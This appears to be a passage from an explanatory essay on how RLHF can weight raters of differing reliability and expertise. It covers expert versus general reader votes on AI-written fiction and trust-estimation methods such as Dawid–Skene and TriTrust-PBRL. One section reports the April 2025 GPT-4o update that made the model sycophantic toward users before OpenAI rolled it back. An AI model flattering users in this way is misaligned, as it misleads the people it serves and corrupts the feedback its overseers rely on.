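The paper gives these results mainly as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For experts judging quality after fine-tuning, the ratio is 1.87, but this does not mean that the AI passage won 1.87 votes for every vote the human passage won. The ratio compares the odds of the AI passage winning with the odds of the human passage winning. If the AI passage wins with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p) and the human passage's are (1 − p)/p. Dividing one by the other gives

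odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The square root of 1.87 is about 1.37, so the AI passage won 1.37 votes for each vote the human passage won, or 58% of the votes. By the same calculation, the "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing that the paper reports for experts before fine-tuning means that human writing won a little under three votes in four.

Both groups now favoured the AI passage, so no mix of their votes would reverse the average result, but the mix would affect how strongly the model learned that preference. The gap in reward is about 0.31 with experts alone and about 0.84 with general readers alone. With the weak penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), the ideal policy would favour the AI passage by about 23 to 1 on the experts' votes and about 4,600 to 1 on the general readers'. A model trained on the experts' votes would therefore produce the other kind of writing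 more often.

Preferences also varied by the author being imitated, which these averages don't show. With the two groups pooled, readers preferred the AI's writing in 93% of votes on imitations of Cheryl Strayed and 49% on imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro. When asked about style, they chose the AI imitation of Tony Tulathimutte only 18% of the time. General readers cast seven-eighths of those votes, so the figures mostly reflect their opinions. GPT-4o also corrected the AI passages' grammar and inconsistencies before anyone judged them, and the researchers regenerated any that left out required content.

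*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) is not separate evidence about experts, because it shares its 28 writers, 50 authors, numbers of pairs and ethics approval number with the study discussed above. It found that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning, which makes the gap between the groups seem larger. The figure is higher because it counts pairs instead of votes, and a passage needed only two of the three expert votes to win its pair. A developer who records only the majority's choice for each pair would exaggerate a group's preference in the same way.

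The related report used 131 general readers, with five judging each pair. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between these readers and the experts after fine-tuning. The difference is clear with 516 general readers, so 131 were probably too few to detect it.

### Do other general readers like AI prose?

A larger study suggests that general readers' preference for AI writing extends beyond imitations of famous authors. The Indian Express reports that Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran three experiments with 2,587 people in the United States. They used three short stories from established literary journals and three similar ones they had generated with ChatGPT 4.0. In the first experiment, people who read the AI stories rated them as better and more absorbing than people who read the human stories rated theirs. Participants also rated a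 story higher when told that a person had written it, whether or not this was true. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories did especially well with readers who mistook them for human work.

In the other two experiments, participants saw two stories and were asked which one a person wrote. In the first, 39.4% were right, compared with 52% in the second, months later. Guessing would give 50%, so the first group seems to have relied on a misleading clue. People who judged by the language or by their own enjoyment tended to be wrong, which would make sense if they preferred the AI story and assumed the better story was the human one.

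The study had many readers but only three stories of each kind, so other stories might have produced a different result. It also had no separate group of experts. Self-Publishing Advice, a site for independent authors, says that participants rated their own expertise in literature and in AI, but someone who claims to be an expert reader isn't necessarily a practising writer. The study therefore supports the claim that general readers often like AI prose, but provides little evidence about how experts differ from them.

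Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. That is close to an even split, and the readers had chosen to take a quiz about AI writing.

The models these researchers name are all several generations old. Fine-tuning GPT-4o reversed the experts' average preference, so their votes on its prose without fine-tuning are a poor guide to how they would vote on its successors' prose. A newer model may have lost the habits that experts disliked, or acquired others that general readers have not yet noticed. A developer would have to measure the 28% threshold again for each new model, so it is best read as an example of how much the mix of raters can matter.

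### Better judgement or a different standard?

Experts agreed with each other more than general readers did, and the reasons they gave offer some support for the idea that this may reflect better judgment. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers tended to prefer writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, and often called a passage moving without saying what made it so. Experts wrote longer explanations, discussed the narrator's voice and the use of images, and often pointed to the same lines. Two experts judging an imitation of Annie Ernaux independently complained that one passage explained too much.

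The experts may agree with each other partly because they learned to read in the same way. All 28 came from similar programmes, and they also wrote the human passages. One writer said an MFA "pushes you to write in this very specific and sort of odd way", and another compared the uniformity of AI prose to that of MFA graduates. A panel of crime novelists or newspaper editors might agree among themselves just as closely but prefer different passages.

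One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, but Wallace was known for very long sentences. If the reader was asked which passage sounded more like Wallace, they lacked knowledge that an expert would have had. If they were asked which passage was better written, they may have understood the style and disliked it. Only the lack of knowledge is a reason to trust experts more. How much weight to give the dislike depends on how tastes differ among the readers the model will serve.

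The experts also marked down writing that was recognisably AI-generated. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every passage through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. Before fine-tuning, the estimated chance that an expert would choose a passage as better written fell from 69% at a Pangram score of 0.1 to 31% at a score of 0.9. For general readers, it rose from 44% to 56%.

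The finding that experts disliked passages with high Pangram scores adds little to the finding that they preferred the human ones. Pangram gave nearly all the human passages a score close to 0 and nearly all the AI passages a score close to 1, so its score did little more than identify who had written the text. The density of clichés is more informative because it measures something in the prose. It accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. Together, all three features that the researchers measured accounted for about 25%, which leaves most of what the experts objected to unexplained.

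Some of the penalty could be prejudice. The readers saw no labels, but they could still guess, and experts who teach or edit students' work see a lot of AI prose. One of the writers, who often edits school essays, considered herself "pretty good at identifying AI-generated essays". An expert who suspects that a machine wrote a passage may enjoy it less for that reason alone. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants in which people enjoyed identical text less when they believed AI was involved. Justin Berg, who ran the circus study, is one of the researchers.

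Labels saying whether a human or an AI wrote a text may sway model judges more than people. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, asked 556 people and 13 AI models to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, with and without labels. The labels shifted people's choices towards writing labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and the models' choices by 34.3. A developer who replaces human raters with a model would therefore need to hide the source of each text, and clues in the text itself could still bias the result.

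After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only 3% of the AI passages, and the experts came to prefer them. The prose may have improved once the clichés were gone, or the experts may have stopped suspecting that a machine wrote it. Showing experts the same passage under different labels would help separate these explanations, because any change in their votes could come only from what they believed about its author.

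Experts may also dislike some phrases because they have seen them too often. Someone who has read hundreds of AI passages will be tired of phrases that a newcomer finds fresh. A general reader who judges a few pairs has little chance to notice the repetition, but would encounter it eventually if they used the model every day. In that case, experts would be predicting what general readers will come to dislike, much as the circus creators predicted what audiences would enjoy. None of these studies followed readers over time, but researchers could test this by having general readers use a model for several weeks and checking whether their votes move towards the experts'.

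### What happened when OpenAI followed its users

The literary studies recorded no outcome after the vote that could show which group was right. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, did have a later result.

OpenAI describes its expert testers as experienced model designers who know the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Before each launch, they talk to the new model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". They had a vague sense that this update was slightly off. They did not explicitly raise sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

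OpenAI's automated tests showed no general problem, but none checked for sycophancy. The small user trial was an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses, and how people use the model. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but released it because users had reacted positively.

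The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, which gave a standard for saying the testers were right. The writers who judged literary prose had no such document. But one episode cannot show how reliable the testers are. OpenAI does not report how often they have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight a vague warning deserves.

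In the trial, users reacted to individual answers, and an agreeable answer can be pleasant to receive. Once the model was in general use, their feedback helped expose the problem. The same people can give misleading feedback about one response and useful feedback about a model they have used for a few days, so a developer may need to weight feedback by how it was collected as well as by who gave it.

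Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques to make the model less sycophantic.

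Most of these commitments concern the decision to release a model. In the two statements, OpenAI neither gives a new weight for users' clicks in the reward nor says that testers' impressions will become part of it. A tester who can block a launch can keep a flattering model from the public, but the next model will learn from the same mix of feedback unless OpenAI also changes the reward.

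## Can a critic's reliability be inferred from the votes alone?

RLHF usually provides no later result to show which critics deserved trust. But the votes carry some information about the critics, because people who are often right tend to agree with one another more than people who guess. Several methods use this agreement to estimate how far to trust each critic. They depend on an assumption about the majority, which is easiest to understand after a case that requires no estimates.

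### Combining critics of known accuracy

Take a question with a right answer, such as which of two poems is a correctly formed villanelle. Each critic answers correctly with a known probability p and votes independently of the others. Nitzan and Paroush showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that the best rule is a weighted vote, in which each critic has the weight

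ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins.

The formula comes from asking how much one vote should change our mind. A vote for poem A from a critic with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is the right answer as if B is. If the votes are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and each critic's weight is the logarithm of her ratio. A critic who guesses has p = 0.5 and a weight of zero. One who is right only 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so her vote for A counts as evidence for B.

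A peer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a reader who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five such readers have a combined weight of 2.03, so the peer's answer wins even if all five vote against her. Six have 2.43 and can outvote her. Both margins are small. When five readers oppose the peer, she has only about a 54% chance of being right.

*Between the expert and majority rules*, by Berend and Sapir, gives results for groups of five critics with random accuracies between 50% and 100%. Counting all five votes equally is the best rule for only 2.2% of these groups, and following the most accurate critic alone is best for 19.9%. The rule that is most often best, at 22.9%, gives the most accurate critic two votes, the next three one vote each and the least accurate none. These figures show how often each rule is best but not by how much, so a simple count may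 often be only slightly worse.

Nitzan and Paroush assumed that the critics had identical objectives and differed only in ability, which excludes differences in taste. Independence is a strong assumption too. If the five readers all miss the same fault because none has seen a villanelle before, their five votes contain no more evidence than one, and the right total is 0.41 instead of 2.03. Log-odds weights count each reader in full even when they always agree, whereas the learning rule from the coloured-squares experiments divides credit between such readers.

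### Scoring critics without an answer key

A developer rarely knows p. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the critics' accuracy and the right answers together. A simplified version has three steps:

1. Guess the answer to each question, at first by majority vote.
2. Score each critic by how often they match the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, weighting each critic by their score, and return to step 2 until the guesses stop changing.

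The full method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses and keeps a table of error rates for each critic, which can distinguish someone who calls too many ties from someone who picks the wrong poem. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the method to language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They note that each round raises the probability of the observed votes until the estimates settle at a local optimum. This guarantees a good fit to the votes, but the guessed answers may still be wrong.

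Suppose three general readers and two peers compare ten pairs of poems. The readers always agree with one another, and both peers dissent on four pairs. The readers are the majority, so the first pass gives each reader 10 out of 10 and each peer 6 out of 10. A perfect score would produce an infinite weight, so we add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record. The weights are then 2.40 for each reader and 0.34 for each peer. On a disputed pair, the vote changes from 3 against 2 to 7.19 against 0.67, which corresponds to odds of about 680 to 1 in the readers' favor. The next pass gives the same guesses, so the process stops.

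The votes don't show that the readers were right, since the peers might have been right on all ten pairs and the readers wrong on four. The method gives a higher probability to the readers being right because that leaves two critics with imperfect records instead of three. Each record of six matches in ten multiplies the probability of the votes by 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 1 in 840, so the extra reader makes this explanation about 840 times as probable as the other. But if all three readers missed the same faults for the same reason, their agreement amounts to one piece of evidence. Counting them as one critic, and the peers still as two, would favour the peers by the same factor.

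The peers do much better if the readers vote at random. Suppose the two peers always agree. The majority then goes against them only when all three readers vote the other way, which has a probability of 1/8, so the peers' expected score on the first pass is 7/8, or about 0.88. A reader matches the majority when she votes with the peers or when all three readers vote against them, so her expected score is 1/2 + 1/8, or about 0.63.

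These scores correspond to weights of 1.95 for each peer and 0.51 for each reader. The peers' combined weight is now 3.89 and the readers' is 1.53, so the peers' choice wins even when all the readers vote against it. On the second pass, the peers match every guess and the readers match about half.

Two peers can therefore gain influence over a larger number of readers without anyone checking an answer. The method rewards agreement, which is good evidence of accuracy only if the critics have no other reason to agree. Two peers who had learned the same mistake from the same teacher would gain just as much influence.

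### Learning trust and reward together

Dawid and Skene's method compares votes on the same question, and many comparisons in RLHF receive only one vote. A reward model can get around this, because it learns from every pair and can predict a score gap for pairs that a given critic never shared with anyone. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this in TriTrust-PBRL, a method for training simulated robots from comparisons of their movements. It adds a trust weight α for each critic to the Bradley–Terry model:

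P(critic chooses A) = σ(α × d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

As before, d is the score of A minus the score of B. Setting α to 1 for everyone gives the ordinary model. If d is 2, a critic with α = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with α = 0.25 does so 62% of the time, and one with α = 0 is guessing. A critic with α = −1 usually picks the worse option, so they choose A only 12% of the time.

Training adjusts α after each vote. Let y be 1 if the critic chose A and 0 if she chose B. Following the gradient of the loss gives

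new α = old α + step size × (y − σ(αd)) × d

When a pair has d = 1, the model currently scores A higher, and it gives a critic with α = 0 a 50% chance of choosing A. If she votes for A, her α rises by 0.5 times the step size, and if she votes for B, it falls by the same amount. A critic who keeps agreeing with the model's scores therefore gains trust, while one who keeps opposing them ends up with a negative α, and the model then treats her votes for B as evidence for A.

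For a critic who votes at random, these changes cancel on average when α is zero. If her α has drifted up to 1, the model's predicted probability that she chooses A is 73%. A vote for A then raises α by 0.27 times the step size and a vote for B lowers it by 0.73 times the step size, so on average α shrinks back towards zero.

This update has the same form as the hunter's rule, where α stood for the learning rate. The hunter learned from the result of a hunt, but this model compares each vote with scores it learned from the same critics. If those scores are wrong, critics who correctly disagree with them lose trust.

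### Why the majority decides

Three honest critics and one who always prefers the worse option can produce exactly the same votes as three contrarians and one honest critic, and more data would not help distinguish the two groups. This is because reversing the sign of every score and every trust weight leaves each product αd unchanged, so the probability of every vote stays the same. Hosseini and colleagues prove that when critics judge overlapping pairs and the trust weights have a fixed scale, the votes determine the reward except for its overall sign and an added constant, which does not affect any comparison.

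In the stabilised version, the starting point determines the sign. All scores begin at zero and all critics begin with equal trust, so the first step is close to an ordinary fit to the pooled votes. The larger side of the vote therefore sets the sign, and later steps increase trust in the critics who agree with it. This finds the right reward under what the paper calls the reliable-majority condition, which requires accurate critics to outnumber those who err in a consistent direction.

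Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known reward and ran each pool of four critics 200 times. A reliable critic's votes followed the true reward with some noise, and an adversarial critic's votes followed the reverse of that reward. The table gives the share of runs that found the right reward, which the paper defines as one with a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward.

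| Pool of critics | Stabilised version | Start from large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The last row shows that the stabilised version fails as consistently as it succeeds. With three adversarial critics, it learned the reversed reward every time, treating the adversaries as reliable and inverting the one reliable critic's feedback. A random start sometimes avoided this, but only because the result then depended less on the majority.

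The researchers then tried every possible mixture of reliable, random and adversarial critics in pools of ten, 66 in all. The stabilised version found the right reward in about 99% of runs when reliable critics outnumbered adversarial ones. It did little better than chance when the two were tied, and failed when adversarial critics outnumbered reliable ones. Random critics had little effect, though a large number of them could make the result less clear near a tie. "Majority" here therefore means more reliable critics than adversarial ones, even if most of the pool is unreliable. Three reliable critics could in principle be enough in a pool with five who guess and two who are consistently wrong.

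A partly adversarial critic need not cause trouble. In runs where three of the four critics were reliable and the fourth had a weak but steady tendency to choose the worse option, the fourth critic's trust weight became mildly negative. When she reversed her votes only some of the time, it settled near zero or slightly above.

The robot experiments tested whether better trust weights lead to better behaviour. In one task, a simulated arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one of the four critics always preferred the worse attempt. TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all critics alike, stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious votes one at a time, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 points and the best competing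 method scored 570. The gaps were smaller when the unreliable critic voted at random instead.

A consistently wrong critic could even be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a pool of two reliable critics, two random ones and one that was consistently wrong produced a score of 533. Replacing the consistently wrong critic with a third random one lowered the score to 263. Having the consistently wrong critic gave a higher score in three of the four matched tests, though each had only five runs, and the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

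In all these experiments, a program simulated the critics by generating their votes from the true reward. In the robot tasks, an adversary was the exact opposite of a reliable critic on every kind of movement. Human critics seldom disagree so completely. A reader who dislikes rhyme will oppose the poets on some pairs and agree with them on others, so a single trust weight, positive or negative, would describe her badly. The experiments show that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold and identify exactly where it stops working, but they provide no evidence of how often real pools of critics meet the reliable-majority condition.

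An earlier method, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), trained a Pac-Man player using both the game's points and feedback from simulated trainers, who told it whether its moves were right. With eight trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%, its estimates of their accuracy converged on the true values. In tests with a single trainer, one who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. A lone trainer can't be checked against others, but the method could still recognise a bad one because the game's points gave some indication of which moves were good.

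### Reliability in language-model training

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on the comparisons, using the model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model's scores.

Huang and colleagues first run Dawid and Skene's method on datasets with several votes per pair. The method infers which response in each pair is better and removes any pair it classifies as a tie. Training then gives somewhat more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If five raters are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets about 1.7 times the weight of one they split three to two.

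Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate each rater's reliability during training, so they don't need several votes on the same pair. If the model gives a probability m that a rater chose the better response, and the rater's reliability is r, the probability that the vote is correct is

c = mr / (mr + (1 − m)(1 − r))

Training then treats the vote as correct with weight c and as reversed with weight 1 − c. Each rater's reliability moves towards the average of c across their votes. Suppose the model is 90% confident that a rater chose the worse response. If the rater's reliability is 0.8, c is about 0.31, and training mostly pushes against the vote. If it is 0.95, c is about 0.68, and training mostly follows the vote, so the rater can correct the model.

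Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the raters' true reliability if the model's predictions already match the true preferences, which they don't at the start of training. The initial reliability estimates are between 0.5 and 1, which assumes that each rater is right more often than wrong, and the model first learns from the raters' pooled votes. If most of those votes share an error, the model can learn it, and the raters who avoided it can then receive lower reliability estimates.

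*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) assigns a weight to each comparison instead of each critic. A weight of 1 leaves the vote as it is, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. The method first trains an ordinary DPO model on all the votes, then lowers the weights of those that the model strongly contradicts. This works even if nobody recorded who cast each vote, but the system doesn't learn which critics to trust in future.

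It is also hard to tell from a single vote whether that vote is wrong. Luo and colleagues calculate that if a correct vote and a reversed one are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test misclassifies a vote with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true score gap. For the two poems with a gap of 0.85, that is 30%, even for someone who knows the gap. One vote allows a confident verdict only when the gap is very large. Estimating a critic's reliability is more promising, because it combines many votes.

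*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) looks for careless voters among a chatbot's users by showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 74% of the time. A user who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time, and one who pays attention half the time will choose it 62% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, an attentive user would choose it about 37 times and a random one about 25 times, which is enough to tell most attentive users from random ones.

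The developer has to know the 74% figure first. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if attentive users pick it 60% of the time, or could be paying attention a fifth of the time and choosing at random otherwise if attentive users always pick it. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to find the rate, so their method relies on a small group that the developer already trusts.

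Each method makes a different assumption about what most critics, or most votes, are like.

| Source | What the method estimates | What it assumes about the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Each rater's error rates | A true preference exists for each pair, and raters who share an error do not outweigh accurate ones |
| Cao and colleagues | Each rater's reliability | Raters are more often right than wrong, so their pooled votes start the model in the right direction |
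| Luo and colleagues | The reliability of each comparison | Most comparisons are right, and the errors do not mislead the first fit |
| Cai and Li | Each user's attentiveness | Attentive users prefer the stronger model at a known rate, and careless users choose at random |

Cai and Li's assumption can exclude users because of their taste. If a careful user consistently preferred the weaker model's answers, perhaps because they were shorter, Cai and Li's model would classify that user as inattentive and discard the votes.

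Luo and colleagues' method can fail even when most comparisons are right because, as they point out, errors that depend on some feature of the responses can mislead the first fit. Readers who reward a familiar phrase wherever it appears would make such errors. In simulations that reversed 10% to 40% of votes according to a feature of the responses, ordinary DPO learned a preference about 34 degrees away from the true one. Luo and colleagues' correction reduced this angle only to about 32 degrees, whereas training on the true labels gave about 9.

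### Do the methods improve language models?

All four papers report better models. Cao and colleagues tested their method with four training algorithms and two base models. They found gains of up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model.

Huang and colleagues trained models on MultiPref, whose 227 raters include both ordinary raters and domain experts. For Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. But for Qwen2.5 7B trained with DPO, the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

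It is unclear how much of this improvement came from trusting the right people. Huang and colleagues' method removes pairs that it classifies as ties. It classified 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally. The method also improved most scores on HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its raters. There the researchers treated each position in the list of votes as a person. The positions differed systematically in how they scored responses, so they may carry some information about the raters. But the method may instead help largely by removing contested pairs. Removing the pairs that raters felt least confident about did help, though less than the full method did.

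MultiPref could show whether its domain experts receive higher reliability scores than its ordinary raters, which is more relevant to artists. But Huang and colleagues' analysis puts all 227 raters in one distribution, with an average of 0.65 and most scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores mainly belonged to people who had cast too few votes for a stable estimate. An expert who rates only a few pairs because their time is expensive could get a misleading score for the same reason.

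Luo and colleagues deliberately reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a dataset of about 20,000 comparisons, so they knew which labels were wrong. A reward model judged each trained model against one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of the time when trained with 10% of labels reversed and 34.5% with 30% reversed, while their method won between 53% and 55% across that range. Their method also won 52.8% of the time with no labels reversed, so part of its advantage did not come from undoing the reversals. It found only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half the labels it flagged had not been reversed.

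Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model's scores to decide what an attentive user would choose. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, attentive and careless users looked alike, and filtering did not raise the win rate. Selecting users by their true attentiveness would have raised it from 59% to 67%.

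Luo and colleagues' language-model test and Cai and Li's simulation both used random errors, so neither shows how well the methods would work when many careful raters share a mistake or a taste.

### Would literary experts gain or lose influence?

The general readers who judged imitations of famous authors agreed little with one another but still leaned towards the AI passages, choosing them about 57% of the time, compared with 27% for the experts. These readers therefore fit neither of the two simple cases.

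A rough calculation shows how close the result can be. It assumes that each pair is judged by three experts and 19 general readers, the same proportions as in the study, that these percentages apply to every pair, and that the general readers vote independently. The table shows the expected scores from the simplified Dawid–Skene method, counting a tie as half a match. In the first row, the experts also vote independently. In the second, they always vote the same way, but still choose the AI passage 27% of the time.

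| How the experts vote | Experts, first pass | General readers, first pass | Experts, second pass | General readers, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Always together | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Experts who vote independently have almost no influence after the first pass, so the second set of guesses follows the general readers, and the experts match it only 39% of the time. A score below 50% gives a critic a negative weight, so on the next pass an expert's vote for the human passage would count in favour of the AI passage. Experts who always vote together gain influence instead. Although they cast only 14% of the votes, their shared votes settle enough of the close pairs to put them ahead on the first pass, and their lead then grows.

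The real experts fall between these extremes. Two of them chose the same passage in about 70% of cases, compared with 61% if they voted independently and 100% if they always agreed. Whether they would gain or lose trust depends on which pairs of passages they agreed about and how the general readers voted on those pairs, and the averages don't include that information.

A method that learns trust and reward together has a similar tipping point because it starts from the pooled votes. For GPT-4o's passages, the tipping point would be near a 28% share of expert votes, where the pooled preference flips. Below that share, the first fit would reward the features of AI prose, and the method would begin to place less trust in experts who disliked those features. Above it, general readers would begin to be trusted less instead. A developer could therefore reverse which group the system trusted more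 by hiring a few more experts, without any change in how well either group judged the writing.

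## Can a system learn who is expert in what, and whom to ask?

A single trust weight treats a critic as equally reliable on everything she judges. Suppose a poet and a pharmacist both compare a chatbot's responses. Four in five comparisons are between poems, and the rest are between medical answers. The table shows how often each critic picks the better response, with the log-odds weight for that accuracy in brackets.

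| Critic | Poems | Medical answers | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poet | 95% (2.94) | 55% (0.20) | 87% (1.90) |
| Pharmacist | 60% (0.41) | 90% (2.20) | 66% (0.66) |

If each critic has a single overall weight, the system sides with the poet in every disagreement, even about medicine. Separate weights for each subject let it side with the pharmacist in medical disagreements, where he is right 88% of the time. Using a single weight instead lowers overall accuracy only from 94% to 87%, but it lowers accuracy on medical answers from 90% to 55%.

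The overall weights also depend on the mix of comparisons the critics judged. If half the comparisons had been medical, both critics would have been right 75% of the time, and equal weights could not have settled any disagreement between them.

### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave this difficulty its name in research on RLHF and appear to have been the first to study it there. They let a critic's consistency depend on the pair in front of her:

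P(critic chooses A) = σ(β(A, B) × d)

This is the TriTrust-PBRL formula with the trust weight α replaced by β, the critic's expertise on this pair. This β is unrelated to the one that set the penalty in policy training.

They tested the idea by using PEBBLE, which treats all critics alike, to train a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated two-legged walker. Four simulated teachers supplied the votes. All wanted the same behaviour, but each judged one range of movements well and became less reliable outside it. In one version a random teacher answered each question, and in the other the teacher with the highest β for that question did.

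| Who answers | Cart and pole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most expert teacher | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

These are average scores over five runs, with standard deviations. The walker's improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The cart's might be due to chance, because its scores varied so much from run to run.

The experiment measures what a system loses by ignoring expertise. It does not show that a system can discover expertise, because the researchers wrote the β functions themselves and gave the program access to them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say that always choosing the most expert teacher would not be feasible with real people, because no algorithm can observe their expertise directly. They add that their first attempts to solve this problem suggested it would be hard.

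Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise because the two movements were too different. Asking about more similar pairs lowered the cart's score to 580, possibly because comparing near-identical movements provides little information. Choosing pairs by balancing similarity against the reward model's uncertainty raised it to 794. All three ways of choosing pairs worked about equally well for the walker.

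Such mismatched pairs are rare in feedback for language models, since both responses answer the same prompt. But judging one pair can still require two kinds of expertise. If a user asks for a poem explaining when to take insulin, a poet may prefer the version with the wrong dose. Changing the weight of her single vote can't separate her judgment of the poetry from her lack of medical knowledge, so the developer would have to ask about the poetry and the medical advice separately.

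### Learning who knows what

Researchers tried to estimate this kind of expertise long before RLHF. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* (2010) described a method for classification tasks that estimates the true labels together with each annotator's expertise, which can vary by item. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) covers later methods that estimate a value for each annotator on each topic.

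Czempin and colleagues brought the idea to preference votes in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (2025). As Hosseini and colleagues describe the method, the probability that critic i chooses A is

σ(βᵢ(s) × d)

where s is the situation that the critic is judging. In a language model, the prompt would play that part. Training fits a neural network for the reward, which supplies d, and the expertise coefficients βᵢ(s) at the same time. A simpler version gives each critic one constant coefficient, much like a trust weight. The votes all come in before training starts, and each choice stands alone without affecting the next situation, which resembles writing one response to one prompt.

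Suppose the model scores medical answer A two points above answer B. The poet's coefficient of 0.1 gives her a 55% chance of choosing A, and the pharmacist's coefficient of 1.1 gives him a 90% chance. If either of them votes for B, training narrows the gap in proportion to the coefficient times that probability, which is 0.055 for the poet and 0.99 for the pharmacist. His vote for B therefore narrows the gap 18 times as much as hers. On a poem, the coefficients would differ and her vote would count for more.

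In their main version, Czempin and colleagues assume that no critic is adversarial and keep the coefficients at zero or above, so training can ignore a critic but cannot invert her votes. This rules out the mirror-image solution, in which the reward and all the coefficients change sign together. However, the model can still fit the majority's votes and push an accurate minority's coefficients towards zero. The researchers also use a subset of votes that they trust to choose among versions of the model saved during training. This lets them reject a version that went wrong, but only if training also produced a better one.

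Separate weights also require the reliable-majority condition to hold in each subject, unless something links a critic's weight in one subject to her weight in another. Suppose a careful reader votes with the majority on 80 poems, where the majority is right, and against it on 20 medical answers, where most of the pool shares a misconception. An overall weight includes her good record on poems, which gives her medical votes some chance of influencing the result. A separate medical weight is based only on answers where the majority is wrong, so she loses trust in medicine even though she deserves it there. Finer weights help when expertise is specific to a subject, but they discard useful evidence when expertise reflects general care and attention.

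*REALM* (2026) tests how well a language model can recover annotators' expertise without any correct labels. The method learns one number per annotator during training, and another version lets expertise vary by task. The researchers set the annotators' true expertise, so they could check the estimates. The method ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen combinations of dataset and annotator pool. On the four datasets with more than two possible answers, it estimated a reliable annotator's expertise as between 0.81 and 0.99, compared with a true value of 0.9.

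The method did much worse on PIQA, a set of questions with only two possible answers. It still ranked the annotators correctly, but it put the reliable annotator's expertise at 0.28. With two options, a person who guesses is right half the time, so guessing is harder to distinguish from knowledge than it is with four options. PIQA is the more relevant case for RLHF, where most votes are choices between two responses. A system might learn that the pharmacist knows more about medicine than the poet but badly misjudge by how much.

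### How many more votes do finer weights need?

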